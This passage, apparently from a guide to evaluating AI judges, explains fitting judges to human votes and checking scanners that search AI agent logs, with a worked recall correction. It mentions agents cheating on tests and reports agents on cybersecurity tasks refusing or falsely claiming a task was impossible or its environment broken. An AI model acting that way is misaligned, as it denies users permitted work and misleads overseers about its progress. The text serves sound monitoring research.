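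A more direct method is to train the judge to predict people's votes. An evaluator could do this with the formula from *JudgeProfile* by fitting the weights to individual votes instead of one reference label per pair. When seven of ten people prefer reply A, their votes then pull the fitted probability towards 0.7 instead of 1. As with other models of raters, the evaluator should test the judge on votes from people outside the training data, and could then measure its rater equivalence.

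### Checking scanners of AI logs

AI agents, which do things such as run programs and browse websites, leave long logs of what they did. Evaluators use automated scanners, many of them AI judges, to search these logs for behaviour such as refusing a task or cheating on a test. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) give guidance on checking these scanners. The group includes researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems.

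They recommend running the scanner first, then having people label logs from every category of its output, including logs in which it found nothing. This makes rare behaviour more likely to appear in the sample, but it can over-represent flagged logs, so an evaluator has to account for the size of each category when calculating recall. Suppose a scanner flags 200 of 10,000 logs. People check 100 flagged logs and find the behaviour in 80, then check 100 unflagged logs and find it in two. Recall within the sample is 80 out of 82, or about 98%. Applying the same rates to all 10,000 logs gives about 160 flagged and 196 unflagged logs with the behaviour, so the scanner's estimated recall is about 45%.

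The scanner's estimated recall is 45 percent, although it caught 80 of the 82 cases in the sample, or 98 percent. The sample overstates recall because it includes half of the 200 flagged logs but only 100 of the 9,800 unflagged ones. Across all the logs, about 160 flagged and 196 unflagged logs should contain the behaviour, so recall is 160 / 356. Precision is 80 percent with or without this correction, because the checked flagged logs were a random sample of all flagged logs. The recall estimate is very uncertain because it depends on only two cases found among the unflagged logs, so an evaluator who cares about missed cases should check many more unflagged logs.

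One careful person or a simple program can label attributes that have a true answer, such as whether a command failed. For harmfulness, quality or tone, Dubois and colleagues recommend several raters, who should not see the scanner's answers. They suggest combining the ratings by majority vote, structured discussion (the Delphi method), or a statistical model that includes each rater's tendencies. A majority vote again forces raters to choose one category and discards their disagreement, so an evaluator should keep the individual ratings and let raters mark more than one category as reasonable.

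Their worked example shows how a definition can change during the check. A scanner looked for refusals by AI agents attempting cybersecurity tasks. Because refusal is relatively objective, only one researcher labelled the logs. On 400 samples, the scanner reached an F1 of 0.998 for detecting whether a refusal had occurred. While reviewing the results, the team noticed that some agents gave up and claimed the task was impossible or the test environment was broken. They decided to count this as an indirect refusal, rewrote the instructions and reran the scanner.

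That decision was about what "refusal" should mean, and the team could not have told from the near-perfect score that it was needed. After such a change, people have to relabel the affected logs under the new definition. Testing on new logs is fairer, because the team wrote the new instructions after seeing the scanner's answers on the old ones. Dubois and colleagues also advise repeating the whole check whenever the model behind the scanner changes, since another model may apply the same instructions differently.
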